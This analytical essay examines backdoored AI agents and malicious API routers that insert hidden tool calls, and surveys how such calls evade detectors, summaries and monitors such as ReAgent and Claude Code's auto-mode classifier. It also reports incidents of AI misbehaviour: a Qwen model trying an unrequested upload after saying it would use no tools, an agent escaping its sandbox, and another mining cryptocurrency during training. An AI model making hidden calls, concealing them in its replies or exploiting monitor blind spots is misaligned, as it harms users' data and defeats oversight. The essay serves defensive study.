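In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happened to agents connected to a malicious router, whereas Liu and colleagues had measured what routers did. They built their own router and connected Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode to it. The agents worked on three real software bugs, and in each run the router inserted one harmful tool call. The researchers wrote 400 of these calls, 100 for each of four attacks: running malicious code, adding faulty code, stealing private data and corrupting the packages a project depends on.

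Without extra safeguards, the agents blocked none of them. In one run, an agent was fixing a bug in a program that checks database queries. At the fourth turn, it downloaded and ran an unrelated script from a remote server.

More cautious settings didn't help. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent may read files but not change them. This restriction is an instruction to the model, so it can't stop a call that the model never wrote. Some agents could ask a second model to review their actions, but the review request passed through the same router. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default setting, which repeatedly asks a person to approve actions, so their results don't show how often an attentive user would have stopped the call.

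In a separate comparison, Fu and colleagues ran Claude Code with four models behind the router. The share of tasks completed fell by 0.9 percentage points for two of them and by 7.3 for the other two. The runs also took 0.3 to 2.1 more turns on average. The experiment used only three bugs, so the losses could be larger or smaller on other work. Still, a developer who checked only whether the bug was fixed would probably suspect nothing, because the losses are small.

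### Why this resembles a backdoor

If the router replaces the model's tool call a_i with a′_i, the harness receives, executes and logs a′_i. To the owner, the model appears to have requested a harmful action in the middle of a task and then finished the task normally, as it would with a Thought-Attack.

Routers can also have something like triggers. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one router in the April study changed instructions only after 50 requests, and another did so only in sessions where the agent ran commands without approval. A tester who sent ten requests through the first router would not have seen the changes.

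In these cases, as with a malicious tool, the model's weights are clean, so replacing the model won't stop the harmful calls. An investigator can find the cause by comparing what the provider's model produced with what the agent received. Fu and colleagues could do this because they recorded both. An ordinary customer has a record only of what the agent received, and Help Net Security notes that no mechanism exists for checking that the two match. The customer can bypass the router for a while by sending the same requests directly to the provider, but if the router acts only under rare conditions, the harmful calls may stop by coincidence.

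The opposite mistake is also possible. Xie and colleagues propose running the router's code in protected hardware so that its operator can't read or alter the traffic, but they assume the model can be trusted. If the model has a backdoor, a router that works correctly will still deliver the harmful call unchanged. The firm that made the tenant's agent can rule out a router as the source of a harmful call if it runs the model on its own computers and nothing stands between the model and the harness.

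### A reputable service and a confidential letter

Awkwardly, the definition can make a good translation company insecure for one letter but not for another, even though its software, staff and translations are the same. If the tenant knows that her agent uses the company and is happy for it to read her letters, the service is not insecure for her. It is insecure for a client's confidential letter if a lawyer's agent sends it there without the client's permission.

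One could object that this use of "insecure" is too broad. Every service is unsuitable for some data, so every service would be insecure for somebody, and nobody could list the insecure APIs. It might be clearer to call the lawyer's API call unauthorised and keep "insecure" for services that are themselves flawed.

It makes more sense to ask whether a service is insecure for a particular owner and particular data than to judge it by reputation alone, even though the answer may change with the next letter. A reputation check would miss the case that matters most for a backdoor, in which the attacker uses a reputable service. In the translation experiment by Yang and colleagues, the favoured service was an ordinary one from a public collection. A safeguard that only looked up each service's reputation would allow both the lawyer's call and a hidden second call to a well-known company, and the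 lawyer's client would lose confidentiality either way.

Whether an API counts as insecure also depends on whose trust matters. The firm behind the tenant's agent may have a contract with the translator and good reason to rely on it, while the tenant has never heard of the company. Because the letter is hers, her agreement should decide whether the translator can receive it, though she may have agreed by accepting terms that name the translator. Her agreement wouldn't cover sending a copy to a second company that the firm itself doesn't know about.

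An owner can have good reasons to trust a service and still be wrong, so a better test is whether the owner would still trust it after learning how it actually handles the data. Customers of the three companies in the Dragos study had no way of knowing about the intruders. By this test, those services were insecure from the day the intruders got in, and the customers were not to blame for using them. If "no good reason to trust" referred to what customers knew, the services would wrongly count as secure until the researchers reported the thefts.

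Privacy promises are a weaker reason for trust than they appear. Some of the stolen requests used a setting that was supposed to prevent the provider from storing anything. The Hacker News also reports that an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the secret links from about two-thirds of the prompts the researchers marked as not for collection or storage. For a confidential letter, the owner would need to know what the service does with a request after answering it, which the answer doesn't show.

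## Why one hidden call endangers the wider system

The copy of the letter on a second server harms the tenant. A stronger claim is that one hidden call can endanger people and systems that have nothing to do with her task. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The agent acts with permissions that someone granted for other purposes.
2. The harness executes well-formed calls without knowing why the model made them.
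3. The results of a call pass into later steps, into memory or to other agents.
4. People judge the agent's work mainly by its final answer.

If these premises are true, one hidden call can do harm beyond the task and go unnoticed. Broad permissions and automatic execution alone are enough for serious harm, because one call that uploads a password can cause it. The harm can spread if later steps use the call's results, and it can continue for longer if people check only the final answers. Evidence that later steps ignore the hidden call would therefore weaken the argument but not refute it.

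### Permissions granted for other purposes

Software permissions usually cover a resource, such as a mailbox or a folder, regardless of why access was granted. Someone who lets an agent read her email to arrange meetings also lets it read the messages from her bank.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent had nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked. Manifold Security found that the software never checked whether a click was real, so another browser extension could fake one and get the agent to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The extension didn't have to break into the mailbox because the user had already given the agent access. The demonstration didn't involve a backdoor, but one in the agent's model could use the same access.

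An owner can avoid much of the danger by giving the agent fewer permissions. An agent that can open only one folder and contact only one service has little else to misuse. *Agents of Chaos*, which reviews 98 sources, also finds that the damage from harmful commands depends on the agent's privileges and on how restricted the environment is where it runs them. With some agents, therefore, one hidden call poses little danger to the wider system.

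Narrow permissions can't fully remove the problem, because an agent needs some access to be useful. The tenant's agent has to read her letter and send text over the internet, which is all the access the hidden call requires. An agent that handles many kinds of work also needs permissions for all of them, unless its owner changes those permissions from task to task.

### A harness that checks only the form

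In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that a Qwen model from Alibaba had made a tool call that tried to upload a file to a storage service in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, was working on a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's job, and its task was to write a rule that detects malicious downloads. Instead, according to *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings, tried to upload a short test string, and checked whether the upload had worked. All of these calls ran despite the statement that the model would use no tools.

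The task gave no reason to expect an upload, but the upload failed because the sandbox had no connection to the outside. This is a good argument against worrying too much about the harness, which doesn't have to identify why a model makes a call if other limits keep the call from doing harm. Human approval might also have stopped the upload, since it is an odd thing to approve during a writing task.

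Both protections depend on circumstances. An agent can write a detection rule offline, but the tenant's agent has to reach a translation service. Constantin quotes Cohere's warning that on a developer's laptop with normal network access, the request would have reached the server "before anyone noticed". Sandboxes can also fail. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and reached outside systems while pursuing its assigned task.

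Human approval protects only users who leave it on. Manifold rated the browser flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", a mode in which the agent reads the data silently. Most of the Codex sessions that passed through Liu and colleagues' decoy routers were running without human approval.

Even attentive users can approve a dangerous action. *Agents of Chaos* notes that an agent may give a misleading reason for a step, or spread the action over several steps that look harmless. Back-Reveal, for example, split its leak into two ordinary-looking calls.

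Limits around an agent's harness can block a call based on its destination or size, but they cannot reliably check its purpose. A hidden call is therefore hardest to stop when it looks like one the task needs.

### What later steps inherit

The output of a hidden call normally stays in the text that the model reads at later steps, though it may have no effect there. *BackdoorAgent* tests whether tampering at one stage changes what an agent does, using seven attacks on agents in four applications: question answering, coding, web shopping and simulated driving. Each attack tampered with only one stage, either planning, memory or tools. The attacker's goals included a wrong answer, a deleted database, a wrong purchase and a sudden stop. For GPT-based models, the paper reports "trigger persistence" of 43.58% for planning attacks, 77.97% for memory attacks and 60.28% for tool attacks.

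#### What "persistence" measures

The three figures are average attack success rates, although the word suggests a count of how many steps a trigger survives. The same numbers appear later in the paper under that name, and averaging the results for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini on code, questions and driving reproduces them. They give the share of triggered runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. If the tampering came early and the harmful action late, a success implies that the influence carried over, but an attack that took effect immediately would also count as a success.

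The averages leave out the web application, where the attacks on GPT-4o-mini almost always failed. Including it would lower the three figures to about 37%, 68% and 52%.

| Application, GPT models | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 56.2% | 85.2% | 43.4% |
| Questions | 23.9% | 60.2% | 56.2% |
| Driving | 50.6% | 88.5% | 81.2% |
| Web (GPT-4o-mini only) | 0% | 5.7% | 3.5% |

Even within these cells, success rates vary widely. The 43.4% for tools in the code application is the average of one attack that succeeded about 83% of the time and another that succeeded 4% of the time.

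Attack success varies as much by model as by task. Outside the web application, planning attacks succeeded in 10.43% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest figure for any model family. In the web application, the planning attack succeeded in 97.39% of runs with the same model, though it never worked on GPT-4o-mini. A buyer who used the published family averages to choose a shopping agent would have been badly misled.

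The memory figure also depends on how much of the memory the attacker controls. The 77.97% rate is for a store with a fifth of its content poisoned. For GPT models, the rate was 53.06% with a tenth poisoned and 97.72% with half poisoned. A hidden call that saved one note would poison far less than a fifth of a large store, but that note can still matter if the agent retrieves it often.

#### How far this supports the premise

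*BackdoorAgent* uses "backdoor" in the broad sense, so only one of its attacks, BadAgent, trains the language model. BadAgent succeeded in 7% to 27% of runs on open-weight models, about 16% on average. The paper is therefore better evidence about what happens to corrupted content inside an agent than about backdoored weights. It is still relevant to hidden calls because an insecure API can also return corrupted content.

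In driving, each altered action changes the situation the agent faces next. The paper uses this to explain why one planning attack succeeded in 92% to 98% of driving runs on five open-weight models but in only 12% to 19% of question-answering runs. The explanation is plausible, but the gap may exist because a sudden stop is easier to cause than a particular wrong answer.

Many hidden calls, like the one in SilentCall, return nothing that later steps use. If the tenant's agent ignores the second server's reply, her translation is unaffected, and the harm is limited to what the call sent out or changed. But an attacker who runs the server also writes its replies, and can design them to influence later steps. Back-Reveal used such replies to draw more information out of the user.

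The evidence about memory and other agents comes mainly from counts of published attacks. *Agents of Chaos* catalogues 34 attacks on memory and document stores, 31 of which take effect when the agent retrieves the stored content, which may be in a later session. All 18 of its attacks on groups of agents spread from one agent to another, though by the review's own account this is partly because of how it defined the category. These counts show that attacks can spread through memory and between agents, but not how often a hidden call would do so.

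### People who see only the answer

The code results in *BackdoorAgent* are the most useful here, because a program can pass its tests even if the agent deleted a database along the way. One memory attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 98.01% of runs, yet the agent still completed 56.74% of its tasks, compared with 58.95% without the attack. Test results alone would show a drop of only about two percentage points.

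The paper makes the same point about question answering and driving, but those figures are hard to interpret. In question answering, one memory attack on GPT-5-mini succeeded 93.48% of the time, while 57.38% of the answers were correct. The paper describes both as measurements of the same runs and gives the attacker's goal as an incorrect answer. The two shares should therefore total at most 100%, but they total about 151%, so at least one must measure something other than what the paper describes.

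Companies often have more evidence of what an agent did than its answers. They may keep logs and monitor their networks, and Cohere noticed the attempted upload because it had a record of the run. Some harmful actions are also obvious from their effects, as Kerkoporta's deletion of the working folder would be.

Reading logs by hand won't find a rare call, though. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000. At that rate, the company calculated, a service that handles 10 million agent turns a week could see up to 100 such calls. Someone who read 1,000 turns a week, chosen at random, would have only about a 1% chance of seeing even one:

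1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 0.01

Software that searches every turn doesn't have this limit, but someone has to tell it what to look for. The premise is nearly true for the tenant, who has only the English letter, but it is much weaker for a company whose security staff check where its agents send data.

### The same call with three sets of permissions

Suppose a backdoor makes a translation agent upload everything it can read to an outside server. The trigger, the call, the server and the attack success rate (say, 92%) are the same in each of the following cases.

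In the first case, a public library uses the agent to translate notices about its opening hours. The agent runs in a container with no keys or other files. The upload contains a notice that is already on the library's website, so the attacker gains almost nothing. If the agent used the server's reply, the attacker could still put the wrong hours in the translation.

In the second case, the agent runs on the tenant's computer and can open whatever she can. The upload includes her landlord's letter, her tax returns and a rental contract with the landlord's bank details. She can't get any of it back, and the harm extends to other people named in the files. The harm probably spreads no further unless one of the files contains a password.

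In the third case, the firm that makes the agent runs it on its own server, which also holds a key to the stored letters of 40,000 customers. The key is the important part of the upload, though it is only a few dozen characters long. Whoever receives it can read the letters from another computer without using the agent again. The agent's log would show one short upload but not the later access to the letters.

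| Agent's access | What leaves | Who is harmed | What the owner still has to do after replacing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secrets | A public notice | Hardly anyone | Check the translations |
| One user's files | Letters, tax returns, a contract | The user and people named in her files | Warn those people; the files are gone for good |
| A company's credentials | A key | Every customer whose letters the key opens | Cancel the key and find out who used it |

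Cohere's tests suggest that the third case deserves attention. The company gave the Qwen model the start of its own command and sampled hundreds of completions. Constantin reports that 23% to 36% of them contacted an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to take credentials, although its sandbox contained none. Such a request only brings a key to the agent, so another call would have to send it out. The keys also expire, and their owner can limit what they give access to.

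#### From attack success to damage

An attack success rate of 92% describes all three agents equally well, so it can't be a measure of damage. For harm that adds up from one run to the next, such as leaked letters, a rough estimate would be

expected loss = triggered runs × attack success rate × share of calls that get out × chance that somebody uses the data × loss when they do

Studies of backdoors mostly measure the second factor, in sandboxes and with invented data. Blocking the network sets the third factor to zero, whatever the second is. The fourth is rarely known, but it isn't zero, since Dragos planted passwords in prompts and someone used them within months of the start of its study.

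For a key, the formula is misleading in the other direction, because the attacker needs it only once. If the hidden call succeeded in just 1% of triggered runs and the trigger appeared in 200 separate runs, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

This assumes the runs are independent, which may not be true if the backdoor works only on certain requests. Even so, a success rate that would count as a failure in a published experiment could expose 40,000 customers.

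### Cases outside laboratories

As of early December 2026, no deployed agent has been publicly confirmed to have made a harmful call because of a backdoor planted in its model. In August, Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), relaying Viola Zhou's reporting in Rest of World, reached a similar conclusion about major Chinese models, even though US officials cite backdoors as a reason to restrict them. The backdoors that Minnich and colleagues and Pogorelec described in November were research demonstrations.

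#### The Qwen upload attempt

The nearest case is the attempted upload by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It happened in Cohere's test environment, but the model is widely used. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports more than three million downloads from Hugging Face and says that Alibaba had not commented by 27 October.

The call was not part of the task and went to an outside server, as a backdoor action might. To show that it was a backdoor, someone would also have to find a trigger that makes the upload much more likely, and show that somebody planted the behaviour. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training.

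When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. A single normal run is weak evidence that uploads are rare, because an action that occurs half the time would be missing from half of all runs. If 300 runs from the start of the task produced no upload, the upload rate for that prompt would probably be below 1%.

Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes a different kind of test. The security company replayed the recorded command up to just before the destination and let the model complete it 64 times. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the completions named 52 different hosts, some of them invalid, so no single host can account for more than 13 completions. A backdoor that sends data to one attacker's server should have produced mostly the same address.

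Small changes in wording also had large effects. When Check Point swapped the names of two programs in an earlier command, it changed how often the model wrote a network command. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. A habit of completing familiar commands would explain this at least as well as a planted rule. But as Wes points out, Check Point's replays begin after the model has started a tool call, so they can't show how often an ordinary request leads to one. The same is true of Cohere's sampled completions.

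Outside researchers think a leftover from training is more likely than espionage, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026). *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that critics also object that the test was limited and that Cohere sells competing models. Wes concludes that the evidence supports an unsafe action but does not prove a backdoor, and advises companies not to give the model broad autonomy until someone has investigated. This advice is sensible because the danger of an unrequested upload depends on what the agent can reach, whether or not anyone intended the upload.

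#### Incidents with other causes

An agent can open an outside connection without an attacker's involvement. *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* (Oramas, 2026) describes a coding agent with 30 billion parameters that, during reinforcement learning, used its computing power to mine cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside address. The researchers confirmed that nobody had programmed this behavior.

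Ordinary malware can also be disguised as a model. In March 2026, someone uploaded a file to Hugging Face that posed as a Qwen2 model and gave an attacker control of any computer that loaded it. halaali198 reported it three days later in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, when it had 108 downloads. The harmful program ran while the file was loading, so the attack didn't depend on the model producing any output.

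Governments and news reports sometimes use "backdoor" for the software around a model. All About Industries' *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* covers a Chinese authority's warning about certain versions of Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic disputes the allegation, which concerns the software around the model, not what the model learned in training.

The OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an incident entry with AI-generated text, comes closer to describing a trigger. It reports that Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws in response to certain prompts, and it mentions "sleeper agent" behaviour. But the flaws are in the answer, not in a hidden call, and a difference between prompts doesn't show that anyone planted a trigger.

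| Case | Where the harmful behaviour came from | Confirmed backdoor in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen upload attempt | The model's output; cause unknown | No |
| ROME's outside connection | Behaviour that emerged in training | No |
| False Qwen2 model | A program inside the file | No |
| Claude Code warning | Allegedly the harness | No |
| Flawed code in the OECD entry | The model's answers to certain prompts | No |

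Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are also developing prompt injection tools to use against agents. The stolen prompts in the Dragos study and the tool calls that routers altered in Liu and colleagues' study were also real, but neither required changing a model.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has deployed a backdoored agent. A successful Thought-Attack still produces a correct answer, and even Cohere, with a record of the whole run, could not determine why its test model tried to upload a file. But attackers also have easier methods, such as malicious files, which need no training data, and prompt injection, which works on models the attacker has never modified. An investigator who finds an unexplained call should therefore check the tools, the router and the content the agent read before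 suspecting the weights.

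## Detecting a hidden call

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tried to catch their backdoored shopping agents automatically with DAN, a detector that several of them had helped build for text classifiers (models that sort text into a few categories). DAN missed nearly everything when they used it on the agents.

DAN works on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token as it processes text. It measures how far a hidden state h lies from those of clean examples:

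d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average hidden state of the clean examples, and Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. A deviation counts for less in a direction where clean examples vary a lot. The detector flags any example beyond a threshold. Yang and colleagues set this threshold so that the detector would wrongly reject 5% of clean examples. The table shows the share of poisoned examples the detector missed.

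| | Trigger in the request | Trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| Defender doesn't know which step to check | 95.0% to 96.0% | 100% |
| Defender knows which step to check | 82.6% to 90.8% | 100% |

The ranges cover two ways of summarising a thought, by its last token or by the average over all its tokens. The bottom row shows a best case that no real defender would have.

In a random pair of one poisoned and one clean example, the poisoned one had the larger distance 62% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the two groups overlapped so much that a threshold high enough to leave 95% of the clean examples unflagged also missed most or all of the poisoned ones.

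Backdoors are harder to detect in agents than in classifiers because an agent's thoughts are long and varied, while a classifier outputs one label from a short list. A clean shopping agent may compare prices in one thought and notice a wrong size in the next. This variety makes Σ large, so even an unusual thought gets a modest distance. The only sign of the backdoor may be a brand name. If the name takes up two tokens in a thought of 100, it contributes only 2% of the average, although later tokens may also reflect it a little. Each run also has several thoughts to check. If there are five, and false alarms on them are independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of runs allows a rate of only about 1% per thought.

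Yang and colleagues did not test DAN on their translation experiment, but they expected Thought-Attacks to be even harder to detect. The telltale phrase in that experiment would be the name of an ordinary translation service, which also appears in clean thoughts.

*BackdoorAgent* reports similarly weak results from a test that looks for unusually probable tokens in the output. The words the attacker wanted were more probable on average, but the difference was small and inconsistent. The paper attributes this to harmful steps being mixed in with ordinary ones. A simpler reason may be that most of its attacks don't change the model's weights, so the model has no trained response whose probability could stand out.

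### What a defender can inspect

| What the defender inspects | What this requires | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer | The answer | Everyone, including the tenant |
| The reasoning | The full thoughts; DAN also needs hidden states | Whoever runs an open-weight model |
| The match between request, reasoning and action | The request, the full thoughts and the calls | Whoever runs an open-weight model, and some customers of hosted ones |
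| The tool call | The calls, preferably with the user's messages | Whoever runs the harness |
| The weights | The model file, and sometimes a clean model to compare it with | Anyone who downloads the model; sites that distribute models |

Reading an agent's reasoning can reveal a hidden call when the backdoor depends on that reasoning, as Kerkoporta seemed to in the tests by Syros and colleagues. But defenders can't count on every backdoor depending on it.

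### The final answer

In September 2026, Pallakonda and colleagues measured how little an agent's reply can reveal about a hidden call. They trained the SilentCall backdoor into two Qwen3 agents, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which do software tasks by running shell commands. When the date supplied by the harness reaches a chosen year, the agent makes the call the user needs and also makes one that uploads the user's credentials.

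Six versions of the backdoored models were tested on 1,000 requests with the trigger and the same 1,000 without it. With the trigger, each version made the hidden call at least 99.6% of the time. Without it, the rate was at most 0.6%. None of the replies mentioned the upload.

In 95% to 97% of cases, the hidden call accompanied the one the user had asked for, which suggests that the agent still did the requested work. That figure is a little strange, because the same models made the intended call on only 88% to 90% of requests without the trigger. The two measures probably use different definitions of a match.

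The backdoored models didn't mention the extra call because the replies in their training examples never did. When Pallakonda and colleagues gave the original 4B and 8B models the same call and its result as part of a conversation, over 90% of the replies mentioned the upload. An untampered agent may therefore be fairly open about what it did, but an owner who relies on a backdoored agent's summary is trusting replies that the attacker has trained it to give.

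Benchmark scores did not help detect the backdoors either. The backdoored 8B models averaged within 0.6 points of the original across 18 benchmarks. The backdoored 4B models lost 5.9 to 6.6 points, but a clean model with the same kind of extra training lost 7.2.

Pallakonda and colleagues also used four benchmarks to check whether poisoning had damaged the models' honesty or fairness. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the 8B model with ordinary poisoned training scored 55.6%, close to the clean comparison model's 55.3%. Poisoning therefore does not appear to explain the drop from the original model's 67.0%. On another benchmark, the backdoored models did better than the clean one. The only large gap, 7.7 points on a test of social bias, appeared at one model size and could be chance.

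None of these questions contained the trigger. Running them with different dates would have exposed this backdoor if someone had watched the calls. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest tests that vary the context, the tools and the sampling settings, with more intensive testing wherever the behaviour starts to change. Nobody yet knows how to build such a test that covers enough conditions.

A firm that trains its own agent may also fail to notice the backdoor during training. Four runs of the smaller model on equally large datasets ended with almost identical training loss, the usual measure of how well a model has learned its examples, yet the hidden call's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Adding more clean data would not have helped, because across 161 runs, whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

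### Comparing the request, the thoughts and the actions

The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) finds few defences made specifically for backdoored agents. One is ReAgent, from *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025). It is based on the observation that a triggered agent often does something that does not follow from its reasoning, or reasons about something the user never asked for.

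ReAgent makes two comparisons. During the run, it checks whether each action a_i is consistent with the thought t_i before it. If the thought is about finding a file and the action deletes the folder, ReAgent flags the step. When the run is over, it gives the model the thoughts alone and has it work out what the user must have asked. It then compares this reconstructed request q′ with the real one, q. In short, it raises an alarm if

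c(t_i, a_i) = 0 for any step i, or c(q, q′) = 0

where c is 1 for a consistent pair and 0 for an inconsistent one.

A backdoor that changes only the agent's action creates a mismatch with the agent's thought. If it also changes the thought, the harmful aim should appear in the reconstructed request.

The agent's own model makes both comparisons, with a few worked examples in its instructions, and explains each verdict. In one comparison, adding the explanations reduced the share of clean runs that ReAgent flagged from 38% to 6%. Standard text-similarity measures did badly because a reconstructed request may differ from the real one by a single important word.

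Li and colleagues tested three models on file management, databases and online shopping. An attack counted as a success if the harmful action occurred and ReAgent didn't flag it.

| Task | What the backdoor changed | Attack success with ReAgent | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Thought and action | 24% to 30% | 4% to 5% |
| Files | Action only | 24% to 47% | 3% to 6% |
| Databases | Thought and action | 4% to 10% | 6% to 8% |
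| Databases | Action only | 2% to 33% | 5% to 10% |
| Shopping | Thought and action | 12% to 37% | 16% to 24% |
| Shopping | Action only | 10% to 48% | 12% to 22% |

In the best-known result, the defence left the attack with a 4% success rate for databases, with GPT-3.5-Turbo and a backdoor in both thought and action. Of two other defences, rewording the request left the success rate at 98%, and comparing several answers from the model left it at 92%.

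The 4% means that ReAgent detected 96% of the attacks, but the comparison that made most of the detections in this test runs after the agent has finished. By then, the agent has already deleted the database rows. If a hidden call uploads a password, the owner can change it after the alarm, but the attacker has already received it.

#### The translation case

Li and colleagues did not test ReAgent on a Thought-Attack like the one in the translation experiment, so the following analysis is inferred from ReAgent's design.

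Suppose the tenant asks for a translation, and a backdoor makes her agent choose the attacker's favoured service. Its thought is "the text is German, and this service can translate it". The agent then calls that service, so the first comparison shows no mismatch. The reconstructed request is "translate a German letter into English", which is what she asked for, so comparing the requests doesn't reveal the bad choice of service either.

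The reconstructed request might include the service's name, and a strict comparison could then raise an alarm because the tenant never named one. But a clean agent also has to pick a service, and its reconstructed request could include that service's name just as easily, so ReAgent would flag both agents or neither.

The shopping results support the same conclusion. ReAgent often caught the preference for Adidas because the brand appeared in the reconstructed request, but it also raised the most false alarms on shopping tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ReAgent struggles when the harmful action fits what the user asked for.

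The check should do better if the agent sends the letter to the right translator and also to a second server. Either the thought omits the second call and doesn't match the action, or it includes the call and the reconstructed request has an extra recipient. Even then, the owner is asking a suspect model to judge its own behaviour. Li and colleagues assume that the model can still analyse its actions properly, which was reasonable for the backdoors they built. Running the check with a different model would remove the need for that assumption.

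### The tool call itself

A monitor can check an agent's calls without any analysis of the model itself. Pallakonda and colleagues built one that works in two stages, before the harness executes anything. First, a classifier with 66 million parameters, very small by current standards, takes only the call as input and labels it safe, warning or critical. If the label is critical, a larger language model reads the conversation so far and judges whether the call serves the user's request.

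The second stage is needed because many alarming commands are legitimate, such as deleting files when the user asked for it. Boisvert and colleagues attributed the failure of the guardrails they tested to not accounting for this kind of context.

Pallakonda and colleagues tried the monitor on 10,007 shell calls, of which 6,826 were legitimate and 3,181 malicious.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
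|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

They recommend the second version, which needs no outside service. In ordinary use it should be faster than the table suggests. Almost a third of the test calls were malicious, so 42.9% of all calls went to the judge, which takes about 1.2 seconds. With hardly any malicious calls, only about 16% would go there, and the average delay would fall to roughly 200 milliseconds:

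4 + 0.1635 × 1,200 ≈ 200

The monitor detected all 3,181 malicious calls, but they were all the same upload placed in different conversations. The test therefore shows that the monitor consistently recognises one harmful action, and provides little evidence about whether it would detect others. It is encouraging that this particular upload was not in the classifier's training data, but that data did include credential theft as a critical category.

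#### Ten malicious calls in 100,000

The 1.73% is a rate per legitimate call: the monitor flagged about 118 of the 6,826. What an owner wants to know is how many alarms are real, and that also depends on how common malicious calls are. If p is the share of calls that are malicious, d the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of legitimate calls that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

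Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls, 10 of them malicious. The monitor catches all 10, but it also flags 1.73% of the other 99,990, or about 1,730 calls. About 0.6% of the alarms are real (10 of roughly 1,740).

About 96% of the alarms were real on the researchers' own test calls, 32% of which were malicious. The invented example uses the same monitor, but only 0.01% of its calls are malicious. At that rate, half the alarms would be real only if the monitor flagged about one legitimate call in 10,000, roughly 170 times fewer than it does.

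The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the trigger fires, and hidden calls are harder to detect when it fires rarely. Once SilentCall's date arrives, nearly every request produces a hidden upload. If each upload comes with one legitimate call, half of all calls are malicious and more than 98% of alarms are real. The alarms would also start on the same day and concern the same destination, which even a busy owner might notice.

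### What makes a monitor usable

Reviewing 1,740 alarms at two minutes each takes 58 hours, and no one will keep that up for long. An automatic response takes far less time, as Anthropic's coding agent shows.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that replaces most requests for the user's approval. When the monitor blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to step in. Most alarms are false, but this matters much less because a false alarm usually leads to just one retry.

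This monitor also has two stages, a quick filter and then a slower check of whatever the filter flags.

| | Quick filter | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Missed, of 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |

The slower check removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous calls that the filter had caught. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for the last row could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

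With the two-stage figures for data theft, the 100,000 calls in the example would produce about 400 false alarms and nine real ones. Just over 2% of alarms would be real, which is acceptable if each alarm only triggers a retry.

Anthropic built the monitor to handle overeager agents, mistakes, prompt injection and models with their own goals, and did not report testing it on backdoored models. Much of its protection should apply to backdoored models too, because it blocks an action regardless of the cause.

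#### What the monitor should see

Auto mode's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's calls. It doesn't receive the agent's reasoning or tool results, because either could contain text that causes the monitor to make a bad decision. Including them also made the monitor worse at detecting overeager actions. A version that received only the calls missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

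There is a good case for hiding a backdoored agent's reasoning from the monitor, since the suspect model wrote it. But the monitor then can't compare the agent's thoughts with its actions the way ReAgent does. An owner could run ReAgent's comparison separately and keep the agent's explanations away from the monitor that decides whether to block.

The monitor also needs a list of the services the owner trusts. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository in use, and owners can add their own services. If the firm behind the tenant's agent listed its translation company, a call to a second, unlisted server would stand out. The monitor would still miss a backdoor that chose between two listed translators, for the same reason ReAgent would.

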